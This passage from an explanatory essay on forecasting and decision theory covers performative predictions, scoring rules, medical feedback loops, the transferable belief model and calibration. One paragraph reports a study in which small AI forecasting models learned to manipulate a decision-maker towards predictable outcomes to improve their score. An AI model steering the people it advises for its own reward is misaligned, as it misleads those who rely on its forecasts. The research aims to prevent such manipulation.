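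James Joyce and Alan Hájek both disagree. Joyce argues that the betting argument relies on a poor way of measuring beliefs. He thinks an agent's beliefs about her own decisions seem so different from her other beliefs because they can be self-fulfilling. Hájek maintains that an agent can rationally assign probabilities to her options while deliberating about them. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years seems to have good evidence about what she will order today, and it would be strange if she lost that evidence when she started deliberating.

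The dispute matters for CDT because CDT requires the buyer to know how likely a box is to hold money overall, and he can't work this out without a credence about his own choice. He can still give a box a 1/4 chance of holding money if he takes it, since this depends only on how accurate the seller is. Joyce denies that CDT forces agents to predict their own acts. But in the Adversarial Offer, the buyer expects the seller's prediction to match his choice three times out of four, so it is hard to see how he could have a credence about the prediction and none about his choice.

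Joyce and Hájek seem right that a deliberating agent can have such credences, but reporting them may not be very useful. If someone asks the buyer about box 1 while he is deciding, his answer will be out of date as soon as he makes up his mind. It is more helpful to say that any box he takes has a 1/4 chance of holding money, which is true whichever one he chooses.

### Forecasts that change the event

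Publishing a forecast can also change the chance of the event. Suppose people are more willing to give to a charity appeal if they expect it to reach its target. Say that if a forecaster announces a probability p of success, the actual chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from announcing it. Here that requires p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

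The Brier score does not reward honesty here, because the forecaster's announcement also affects the remaining uncertainty that is added to her squared error:

| Forecast | Chance of success | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected loss of a forecast p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, the only accurate forecast. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore say that the appeal is certain to fail or certain to succeed, although she believes neither.

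Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the events they forecast, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in its model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores better. It also shows that if the way the chance responds to the forecast is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

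In one of their examples, people read a newspaper's forecast of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their savings. Under the formula given for the readers' reaction, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. The formula also implies that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. This makes the chance of a run 94.6 per cent, for an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10 or 90 per cent. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore probably cause a bank run, even though an honest forecast of 10 per cent would have been accurate.

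How far the best forecast is from the truth depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Let f(p) be the chance of the event if the forecast is p, and let g(p) be how fast an honest forecaster's expected score rises with the probability she reports. If the best forecast is not 0 or 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p),

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. For the Brier score, g/g′ is p − 1/2, so the error tends to be larger when the forecast has more influence or is further from 1/2.

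A scoring rule with a smaller g/g′ would reduce the error. For example, if g(p) is e⁶⁰ᵖ, g/g′ is always 1/60. The best forecast for the charity appeal is then 0.525, which makes its chance of success 0.515. But the same small error lowers the forecaster's expected score about 22,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so she has little reason to be careful about some probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees very small errors for events with two outcomes has this kind of drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the errors as small as one likes.

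They also simulated forecasts of events with five outcomes, using the Brier score and random reactions to the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

The forecaster can reach an honest forecast if she treats the current chance as fixed each time she revises. If she first gives the charity appeal a probability of 0, its actual chance is 0.2. Announcing 0.2 raises the chance to 0.32, and further revisions bring her forecast closer to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of training a forecaster work this way under suitable conditions. The forecaster does not choose among self-consistent forecasts to improve her score, but her starting forecast can affect which one she reaches.

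### Beliefs that affect their own truth

The charity forecaster can report 0 while privately believing that the chance is 0.2. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves considered cases in which an agent's credence itself affects the event, so the agent can't influence the event with one number while believing another. In one of them, a man is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence he has will be correct, so his evidence doesn't determine which he should have. But he has a practical reason to be certain that he will make it.

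Greaves also describes a case in which the most accurate beliefs seem irrational. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 1/2, which gives an expected total Brier loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. But if she could convince herself that there was no child in front of her, the other ten would certainly come out. She could also be certain that they would, so she would be wrong only about the first child, for a total loss of 1.

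It would be absurd for Emily to deny what she can plainly see in order to be right about the other children. Greaves found that a causal version of the rule to maximise accuracy handled most of the cases she considered well, but that no version seemed to give the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's. One reply is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so Emily should get no credit for changing the world to fit her beliefs. This reply seems right, but it means a rational credence is not always the one that would lead to the smallest expected error.

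### Predictions that harm patients

Doctors often use a patient's predicted outcome to decide whether to treat them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts who will survive six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit.

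Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 per cent of these patients survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 per cent survive with radiotherapy and 30 per cent without. When the hospital treated everyone, the probability that the model would rank a random survivor above a random patient who died was 0.60, counting ties as half. Under the new policy it is 0.70. This probability measures the model's discrimination, which is how well its forecasts separate survivors from patients who die. Discrimination has improved because more of the patients with poor forecasts are dying.

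Checking the model's calibration would reveal a change, because the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50 per cent chance of survival, but only 30 per cent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes make no difference to survival. A useful model can also become poorly calibrated. If a model predicts heart attacks and doctors then prevent some of them, its original forecasts will turn out to be too high.

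The hospital could retrain its model on the new data. The retrained model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 30 per cent chance, which would be correct for as long as the hospital refused to treat them. The forecast would be self-consistent and the model calibrated, but the patients would be no better off.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) discusses a similar risk with ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If doctors don't offer it to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10 per cent, survival may fall in some of these groups. Better ECMO technology might later help them, but the hospital wouldn't find out. A forecast can also make its own errors hard to detect without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about.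 For example, doctors might withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. His death would look the same in the records as that of a patient whom treatment could have saved.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that AI systems should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. They could also learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast.

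### Forecasting each option separately

A doctor deciding whether to give radiotherapy needs to know how likely the patient is to survive with it and without it. In the example, a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with radiotherapy and a 30 per cent chance without it, whatever the hospital's policy.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that forecasts conditional on the action taken can be correct even when no unconditional forecast would be. Suppose officials will order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 1/2, and an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above 1/2 then prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast lets it happen, so every unconditional forecast is wrong.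 But a forecaster can correctly say that the chance is 1 without distancing and 0 with it, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through what the officials do.

A forecaster may still have a reason to lie about the options. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. We can illustrate it with a publisher who is choosing between two covers for a book and will use whichever has the better forecast. The book has a 0.5 chance of becoming a bestseller with cover A and a 0.25 chance with cover B. If the forecaster is honest, the publisher uses A, and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she says that A has only a 0.2 chance, the publisher uses B, and her expected loss falls to about 0.19 because the result is easier to predict. Her false forecast for A is never tested, since the publisher doesn't use that cover.

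The publisher could pay her a share of his profits, so that she wants him to choose the better cover. Boeken and colleagues show that he can also reward her for the accuracy of her forecast for that cover, as long as this extra payment is too small to make her prefer the other cover. But he must be able to say how much each outcome is worth to him.

Another of their methods is to score only the squared error and leave out the remaining uncertainty. In the charity example, forecasts of 0 and 1 would then have an expected loss of 0.04, and a forecast of 0.5 would have none. The charity doesn't know the true chance, but it can estimate the squared error by running several similar appeals with the same forecast. If a share s of n appeals succeed, an unbiased estimate is

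(s − p)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1).

For example, if the forecast is 0 and two of ten appeals succeed, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.16/9, or about 0.02. The method needs at least two outcomes, so it can't be used for a single election. It also gives the bank-run forecaster no reason to prefer a forecast of 10 per cent to one of 90 per cent, since either would be accurate once she announced it.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others, so she gains nothing by making the result easier for everyone to predict. For each cover, the publisher goes by the most favourable forecast he receives. Suppose two forecasters both give cover A a 0.2 chance. The publisher uses cover B, and if their forecasts for B are the same, neither gains. If one instead gives her honest forecast of 0.5 for A, the publisher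 uses A. Her expected Brier loss is 0.25 and her rival's is 0.34, so she gains 0.09 by telling the truth. If she exaggerated B's prospects instead, the publisher would use B and her forecast would score worse than an honest rival's.

Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing her report, the publisher chooses the better cover and has honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition guarantees that result. The forecasters have no positive reason to be honest about the cover he rejects, but a bad enough forecast for it would give a rival a chance to profit.

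Hudson also tested the idea on small AI models that forecast the results of eight possible actions. With an ordinary score, the models learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Competition prevented this manipulation and reduced it in models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, so they do not cover forecasters with different information.

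## Should belief and action have separate probabilities by design?

In the cases so far, an agent's credence and her action-guiding probability have differed because of something unusual in her situation, such as forged banknotes or a forgotten waking. Some theories separate belief from action in every case. The most explicit is Philippe Smets's transferable belief model. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1990) distinguishes a credal level, where an agent holds her beliefs, from a pignistic level (from *pignus*, Latin for a bet), where she uses them to make decisions. She has probabilities only at the pignistic level, and works them out only when she has to choose.

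### Weights on sets

At the credal level, the agent divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities. The weight on a set is the part of her belief that supports the set as a whole without favouring any of its members. Her degree of belief in a claim is the total weight on the sets in which every possibility makes the claim true.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, gives the example of a witness who says that a killer was a man. A judge thinks the witness is 70 per cent reliable. She puts a weight of 0.7 on "man" and leaves 0.3 on the set {man, woman}, because an unreliable witness tells her nothing. Her degree of belief is 0.7 that the killer was a man and 0 that it was a woman. A Bayesian uses probabilities for belief as well as action. If he began by thinking the sexes equally likely, his credence that the killer was a man would be 0.7 + 0.3 ×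 0.5 = 0.85. Smets thinks the extra 0.15 would be relevant only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that was half male.

If the judge has to bet, she splits each weight equally among the members of its set. The betting probability of a possibility x is

the sum, over all sets containing x, of (weight on the set) / (number of members).

Splitting the 0.3 equally adds 0.15 to each sex, so she bets on a man at 0.85. The Bayesian makes the same bet but reports a different degree of belief.

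Smets derives the equal split from a consistency requirement. Suppose a host wants to buy the right drink for her guest, and two friends will toss a fair coin to decide which of them visits. One wants cola. The other wants wine or beer, but she has no idea which. She could work out betting probabilities for each friend and average them, or she could average her weights for the two friends and then convert the result to betting probabilities. Smets requires the two methods to agree. With equal splitting, both give 1/2 for cola and 1/4 each for wine and beer. A rival rule, which makes each drink's probability proportional to the total weight on sets that include it, gives the same answer by the first method but 1/3 for each drink by the second. Smets proves that equal splitting is the only rule that meets this requirement, treats all possibilities alike and gives impossible ones a probability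 of 0.

### Peter, Paul and Mary

Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The Transferable Belief Model*, use another murder to show where their theory and the Bayesian one lead to different bets. A crime boss orders one of three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary, to kill Mr Jones. The boss rolls a die to give a man and a woman equal chances of being chosen, but nobody knows how he would decide which man to send. A judge therefore puts a weight of 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. She then learns that Peter has a perfect alibi, which he would have arranged if and only if the boss had not chosen him.

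Under the transferable belief model, the judge revises her weights before she converts them. The 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} transfers to Paul, so she bets on Paul at 1/2. If she had converted her weights first, she would have given Mary 1/2 and each man 1/4. Ruling out Peter would then have left Paul with

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

Let x be the chance that the boss would choose Peter if he wanted a man. For a Bayesian, the probability that Paul did it, given Peter's alibi, is (1 − x) / (2 − x). This is 1/2 if x is 0, 1/3 if x is 1/2 and 0 if x is 1. Smets and Kennes object that the judge has no evidence about x, and that setting it to 1/2 is an assumption, even if a natural one. They compare the die to a pack of cards in which red means Mary and black means a man. None of the cards has Paul's name on it, so it makes no sense to ask how many of them would have selected him.

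In *Probabilistic Belief Change*, Voorbraak agrees that the evidence doesn't determine x, but argues that Peter's alibi should still make the judge less confident that the killer was a man, unless there was no chance of the boss choosing Peter. Suppose she then learns from a reliable report that the boss would have tossed a fair coin to choose between the men. Everyone agrees that she should now bet on Paul at 1/3. It is hard to accept that learning the boss had no preference between Peter and Paul should make her lower her betting probability for Paul from 1/2 to 1/3, as Smets's model requires.

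### Changing the price after the alibi

The change in the judge's prices also exposes her to a Dutch book. Suppose she knows that she will soon learn whether Peter has an alibi. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for £8 that pays £12 if Mary is the killer and refunds the £8 if Peter is. The ticket is worth ½ × £12 + ¼ × £8 = £8 by her betting probabilities. She also bets against Peter, winning 50p if he is innocent and losing £1.50 if he is guilty, which is fair when her probability of his guilt is 1/4. If she then learns that Peter has an alibi, her betting probability for Mary is 1/2, so she sells the bookmaker a £12 ticket on Mary for £6.

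| Killer | Ticket on Mary with refund | Bet against Peter | Ticket sold after the alibi | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | £0 | −£1.50 | no bet | −£1.50 |
| Paul | −£8 | +£0.50 | +£6 | −£1.50 |
| Mary | +£4 | +£0.50 | −£6 | −£1.50 |

This is awkward for Smets, who introduced betting probabilities to avoid Dutch books, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that an agent who changes her probabilities in a non-standard way is not automatically open to a Dutch book. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, the usual argument applies only if she follows an updating rule settled in advance. The judge follows such a rule, so the bookmaker can work out her later prices before he makes the first bet.

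Smets and Kennes answer that the bets belong to different situations. If a bet is called off when Peter is guilty, the judge treats his innocence as a hypothesis and conditions her betting probabilities on it in the ordinary way, which gives Mary a probability of 2/3. Once she knows he is innocent, she revises her weights before working out her betting probabilities, which gives Mary 1/2. They argue that nobody can build a Dutch book by treating the same fact as unknown for some bets and known for others.

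That is true of bets made at one time, but the bookmaker can make two bets on Monday and the third on Tuesday. The judge could protect herself by planning all three on Monday, using Monday's betting probabilities. She would then refuse to sell the last ticket for less than £8, as a Bayesian would, and the probability of 1/2 she gets by revising her weights would no longer guide her bets.

*Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors* (Zhou and Feng, 2015) discusses a puzzle about three prisoners that makes the problem plainer. A court will execute one of the three, chosen at random. A jailer truthfully tells the first prisoner the name of one of the others who will go free. If we know nothing about how the jailer picks a name when he has a choice, transferring the weights raises the first prisoner's chance of execution from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives. A spectator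 who bet at these probabilities would sell a ticket that pays £12 if the first prisoner is executed for £4 beforehand and buy it back for £6 afterwards, losing £2 for certain.

Zhou and Feng's remedy is to add a prior probability over the possibilities. They keep the original weights for belief, and get the weights for decisions by multiplying each one by the prior probability of the set of possibilities it applies to. This coordinates the belief and decision levels, but it also brings back the kind of prior that Smets wanted to avoid.

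### One claim, two prices

Betting probabilities in Smets's model also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose a guard at a power plant sees two unfamiliar alarms. The manual says that circuit C is in one of two states and circuit D in one of three. He knows nothing else about them, so he bets on C1 at 1/2 and on D1 at 1/3. Then he reads that C is in C1 exactly when D is in D1. His degree of belief in each is still 0, but he now has two betting probabilities for what he knows to be the same event.

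A bookmaker might sell the guard a £1 ticket on C1 for 45p and a £1 ticket against D1 for 60p, so that he pays £1.05 and gets back £1. Smets and Kennes reply to a similar example that the agent must choose a "betting frame", a list of the outcomes on which she can place separate stakes, before she accepts any bets. If the guard uses two outcomes, he will refuse the second ticket, and if he uses three, he will refuse the first. This protects him as long as he keeps to one frame. But if the bookmaker offers the tickets a week apart, the guard needs a reason to keep using last week's frame.

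Smets and Kennes use this dependence to measure beliefs. Suppose someone's betting probabilities are 4/9 that John will come tonight and 5/9 that he won't. We then split "John comes" into two outcomes, according to whether some unrelated and completely unknown claim is true. Her betting probabilities become 7/27 for each of these outcomes and 13/27 for John staying away. Only one set of weights fits both sets of probabilities: 2/9 on John coming, 3/9 on his staying away, and 4/9 left undivided between the two. The method recovers her beliefs from her bets only if splitting the outcome by an irrelevant claim makes her willing to pay more for a bet on John coming (14/27 instead of 12/27).

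### Sets of probabilities

Other theorists represent belief by a set of probability functions and use a separate rule to choose an act. Isaac Levi defended such a view in the 1970s, and Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed another in 1982. Their example is Miss Julie, who is deciding whether to bet on tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in one match and thinks they are evenly matched, but she knows nothing about the players in another. If pressed, she might give the first-named player a probability of 1/2 in either match, but she would be more willing to bet on the match she knows about.

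Suppose that for each match she may buy one ticket, on either player, which costs 45p and pays £1 if that player wins. In the match she understands, either ticket is worth 5p more than it costs. In the other match, suppose her set includes every probability from 0 to 1. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would have her judge each option by its lowest expected value. Either ticket's lowest expected payout is zero, so she buys neither.

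Levi's rule eliminates any option that is not best under at least one probability in the set, then compares how badly the remaining options could turn out. Under this rule, Miss Julie should buy a ticket even for the unfamiliar match. Whatever the first player's chance of winning, a ticket on one of the players is worth at least 5p more than it costs, so buying nothing is never best. The same beliefs therefore lead to different acts under different rules, and her set of probabilities does not determine her action-guiding probability until she has chosen a rule.

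Adam Elga objected in 2010 that such agents can turn down a sure gain. If a bookmaker offers Miss Julie the two tickets one after the other and she applies the cautious rule to each separately, she refuses both, although together they cost 90p and would certainly pay £1. She can avoid this by considering the pair in advance. Smets's judge likewise does better by making a plan than by pricing each bet separately.

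Voorbraak applies this approach to the murder. The judge starts with every way of dividing the 0.5 between Peter and Paul, and conditions each on the alibi. Paul's probability could then be anything from 0 to 1/2. On the cautious rule, she would pay nothing for a ticket on Paul and would sell one only for at least half the prize. By reporting the range, she honestly states what her evidence supports. The range is also useful to a police chief, who can infer that Mary should get at least as many detectives as Paul, and that it may be worth finding out how the boss chooses between the men.

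### Believing and accepting

In 1992, the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman separated belief from action in another way. For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose what to accept in a way that they usually cannot choose what to believe. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when she prepares his defence, even though she believes he is guilty.

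Bratman stressed that acceptance depends on context. In one of his examples, a man thinks his chair and his tall ladder are equally likely to be sound, and would bet on either at the same odds. He takes for granted that the chair will hold him, but checks the ladder before he climbs it.

The threshold rule explains this difference without a second probability. Suppose the chair and the ladder each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and checking either takes £1 worth of effort. If a fall from the chair would do £10 of harm and a fall from the ladder £10,000, the expected harm is 1p for the chair and £10 for the ladder, so only the ladder is worth checking. But people rarely have time to do such sums for everything they rely on. Accepting that the chair is sound saves the man from having to consider it. The lawyer accepts her client's innocence because of her professional role, which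 would be a foolish reason to bet her savings on it.

### Reporting one's own evidence

Another reason to have two probabilities is social. People in the effective altruism movement often distinguish an "independent impression", which leaves out what others think, from an "all-things-considered" belief, which takes others' opinions into account. The usual advice is to share the independent impression, clearly labelled as such, and act on the all-things-considered belief.

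Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, examine paintings, half of which are genuine. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Of every 100 paintings that look genuine to Ben, Ann will agree about 68 on average, of which 64 are genuine. She will disagree about the other 32, of which 16 are genuine. In total, 80 of the 100 are genuine, so Ben's impression of 0.8 is calibrated. Once he has heard Ann's opinion, his credence should be 64/68, or about 0.94, when she agrees and 0.5 when she doesn't. These numbers are calibrated too, but relative to more evidence.

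Ben should act on the later numbers. Suppose he can pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if a painting is genuine. Over the 100 paintings, he gains £10 by buying on his impression alone and £16.40 by buying only when Ann agrees.

But if he reports only 0.94, he may mislead a dealer who has also heard Ann say 0.8. If the dealer treats the two reports as separate pieces of evidence, she will count Ann's opinion twice, multiplying odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 16 to 1 to get 64 to 1, or 0.985. If Ben reports his own impression of 0.8 instead, she multiplies 4 by 4 and gets the correct odds of 16 to 1.

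Even more evidence can be lost when people see only each other's actions. Suppose a third, equally reliable expert sees Ann and then Ben buy tickets on a painting. Even if the painting looks like a forgery to her, the odds that it is genuine are 16/4, or 4 to 1, so she should pay 70p as well. So should everyone after her, whatever they see, which means nobody learns anything new from their purchases. If they also stated their impressions, later buyers could learn from those.

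Ben's two numbers come from the same probability function, given different evidence. He would mislead people if he offered 0.8 as his credence after hearing from Ann, but not if he said his own examination supported it. In practice, the two numbers can be hard to separate because experts learn much of what they know from each other.

### Credences or betting odds?

If an agent does have two numbers, Rees finds problems with building decision theory on either her credences or her betting odds. Credences are psychologically accessible, but he thinks that an agent who acts on them directly can lose money for certain in cases like Sleeping Beauty's. Betting odds lead to the most profitable choices, but people rarely know what theirs are unless they are making real bets. We also have to calculate the odds from credences, and in the difficult cases we can find the right odds only by first working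 out the best decision, so we can't use the odds to make that decision.

Rees proposes using betting odds as little as possible and giving the agent two kinds of credence. The agent's ordinary credences are about which world is actual, and her "de se credences" are about her position in it. Beauty has a 1/2 chance of experiencing each of her three possible wakings, because she experiences both tails wakings if the coin lands tails. These chances add up to 3/2, her expected number of wakings. Dividing the 1/2 for the heads waking by 3/2 gives a de se credence of 1/3 in heads, while her ordinary credence stays at 1/2.

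Rees contrasts this with a version of the Dr Evil case in which there is a 1/2 chance that scientists have made a brain in a vat with the same experiences as Dr Evil. The subject might be Dr Evil when no such brain exists, Dr Evil when one does, or the brain itself. Since the subject can't be both Dr Evil and the brain, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. Rees concludes that the subject's betting odds match their credences.

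Having two kinds of credence lets Beauty answer both questions about the coin, but it doesn't determine how she should bet. If she follows evidential decision theory and uses her de se credence, her price for a bet on heads is 1/5. Decisions can also be linked across agents who never occupy each other's positions. Psy-Kosh's deciders, for example, should evaluate their shared policy with a probability of 1/2 even though each has a credence of 0.9.

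### One function and a fuller description

Someone who wants a single probability function can reply that all these second numbers come from an incomplete description. In the murder case, the right bet depends on how the judge learned that Peter was innocent. If the police were required to clear exactly one of the two men, choosing at random if both were innocent, then their clearing Peter would be no evidence about the killer's sex. With x at 1/2, a Bayesian would then bet on Paul at 1/2, as Smets does. If Peter has an alibi whenever he is innocent, she would bet at 1/3. Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* likewise gives two examples with identical belief functions but different Bayesian probabilities. A belief function does not condition on parts of the evidence for which no one has specified probabilities, and those parts can affect the right bet.

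A single function can also represent the difference between knowledge and ignorance. Suppose one judge knows that the boss tosses a fair coin to choose between the men. Another thinks the boss always prefers one of them, and that it is equally likely to be either. After the alibi, both judges give Paul a probability of 1/3. Now suppose each can pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if Paul is guilty, and an undercover agent offers to find out which man the boss prefers. The first judge would learn nothing, because she already knows he prefers neither. The second now gives a probability of 2/3 to the boss preferring Paul, since Peter was more likely to have an alibi in that case. If the agent confirms this, Paul's probability rises to 1/2 and the ticket is worth 10p more than it costs. The information is therefore worth 2/3 × 10p, or about 7p, to her. The judges have the same credence in Paul's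 guilt, but they differ in how they expect new evidence to change it.

This reply is convincing about action. Smets's judge also has to divide 0.5 between Peter and Paul when she bets on them individually, so she makes the equal-split assumption later, and she loses money if her prices change in ways a bookmaker can predict. Like risk-neutral probabilities, a second set of numbers can make calculation easier without adding information to the first set and a full account of the stakes.

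It is less convincing as advice about what to report. If both judges say only "1/3", the police chief can't tell which of them needs the undercover agent. The second judge could instead say that Paul's probability is 1/2 if the boss prefers Paul, 0 if the boss prefers Peter, and 1/3 on her present evidence.

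## How can a calibrated forecaster still make losing decisions?

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as the market's probability for the event. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 200 events, and 120 of them happen, so she is perfectly calibrated. Contracts on 100 of the events cost $0.50 each, and contracts on the other 100 cost $0.75 each. Acting on her probability of 0.6, she buys one of each $0.50 contract and sells one of each $0.75 contract. If 45 of the events in the first group happen and 75 in the second, she loses $5 on the contracts she bought and breaks even on the ones she sold.

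| Price | Her forecast | Share that happen | Her trade | Profit she expects per contract | Actual profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.6 | 0.45 | buys | $0.10 | −$0.05 |
| $0.75 | 0.6 | 0.75 | sells | $0.15 | $0 |

The forecaster expects to make $12.50 in total but loses $2.50. Her forecasts are too high for the events she buys and too low for the events she sells, and the two errors cancel out when she checks her whole record.

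### What calibration guarantees

Calibration does protect people whose payoffs depend only on what they do and whether the event happens. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees for someone who acts on calibrated forecasts. She will do as well on average as the forecasts led her to expect ("no surprises"), and no other way of turning the same forecasts into actions would have done better ("no regrets"). If every contract had cost $0.50, the forecaster would have bought all 100, expecting to make $10, and would have made it.

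The guarantees fail in the example because her payoff also depends on the price, which varies from event to event and carries information she ignored. If she had taken the price into account, she would have given the cheaper events a probability of 0.45, sold those contracts and made $2.50.

The market is less well calibrated than she is, since contracts priced at $0.50 pay out only 45 per cent of the time. But its prices are higher for the more likely events, and their average Brier loss is 0.219, compared with 0.240 for her forecasts. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) asks whether a perfectly calibrated predictor is always better to use than a miscalibrated one. It isn't if someone offers to buy or sell contracts on all 100 events at $0.65. A trader who relied on the forecaster would sell all of them and make $5, while one who relied on the market prices would sell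 the first 50, buy the others and make $15.

### Choosing the overestimates

A trader looks for contracts where her forecast differs from the price. Sometimes they differ because she knows something the market doesn't, and sometimes because she has made a mistake, so choosing contracts this way also selects for her mistakes.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a calibrated forecaster can make losing decisions by choosing the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose a manager compares three projects, all worth nothing. Her estimates are unbiased, but their random errors have a standard deviation of £1 million. The highest of the three estimates will be about £850,000 on average, so she can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 projects, the figure is about £2 million, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat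 It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

Bidders at auctions face a similar "winner's curse", because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It also cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the average winning bid was $10.01. The curse arises because bidders do not allow for the fact that winning is evidence that they overestimated.

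Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the manager knew beforehand. If the true values of projects vary around an average m with variance τ², and her estimates V have errors with variance σ², then, assuming normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of £1 million, and m is zero. The highest of three estimates will then average about £1.2 million. The correction halves this to £600,000, which is what the chosen project is worth on average. She doesn't need to correct again for having chosen the project, because she has already taken into account the estimates she based her choice on.

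The manager's original estimates were unbiased, so repeated estimates of the same project would average its true value. But they were not calibrated, because projects she estimated at £1.2 million were worth half that on average. The correction makes them calibrated.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction lowers her expectations without changing her choice. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose, but doesn't necessarily make it a bad choice. If some estimates are less reliable than others, however, the correction can change which option is best. In an example from a comment on Muehlhauser's post, one box has a reliable label that says it holds 50 gold coins. Nine others have very unreliable labels, the highest of which says 60. All nine hold 45, so someone who picks the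 highest label gets five fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds.

A calibrated forecaster can still suffer from the curse when she compares her forecasts with prices that reflect other evidence. Suppose Ben, the art expert whose impressions of 0.8 are calibrated, can buy tickets that pay £1 if a painting is genuine. Prices follow Ann's opinion, so a ticket costs 20p when she thinks the painting is a forgery. If Ben thinks it is genuine, he buys, expecting to make 60p. But only half the paintings they disagree about in this way are genuine, so he makes 30p on average. If the price reflected both opinions, it would be 50p, and he would break even on average before the exchange's fees and lose money after them.

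### Calibration where decisions depend on it

Forecasts meant to guide decisions may not need to be calibrated everywhere. Zhao, Kim and colleagues introduced decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). It requires forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. More exactly, for every decision-maker in a chosen class, the average loss she would calculate from the forecasts must equal the average loss she incurs.

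For example, suppose a forecaster gives frost a probability of 0.3 on half of all nights and 0.5 on the other half, but frost comes on 40 per cent of nights in both groups. The forecasts are not calibrated, but a fruit grower who covers her trees when the probability is above 0.1 can still rely on them, because she covers the trees every night and the average forecast of 0.4 is correct. A neighbour with a threshold of 0.45 can't rely on them, because he covers his trees whenever the forecast is 0.5, even though the chance of frost on those nights is only 0.4.

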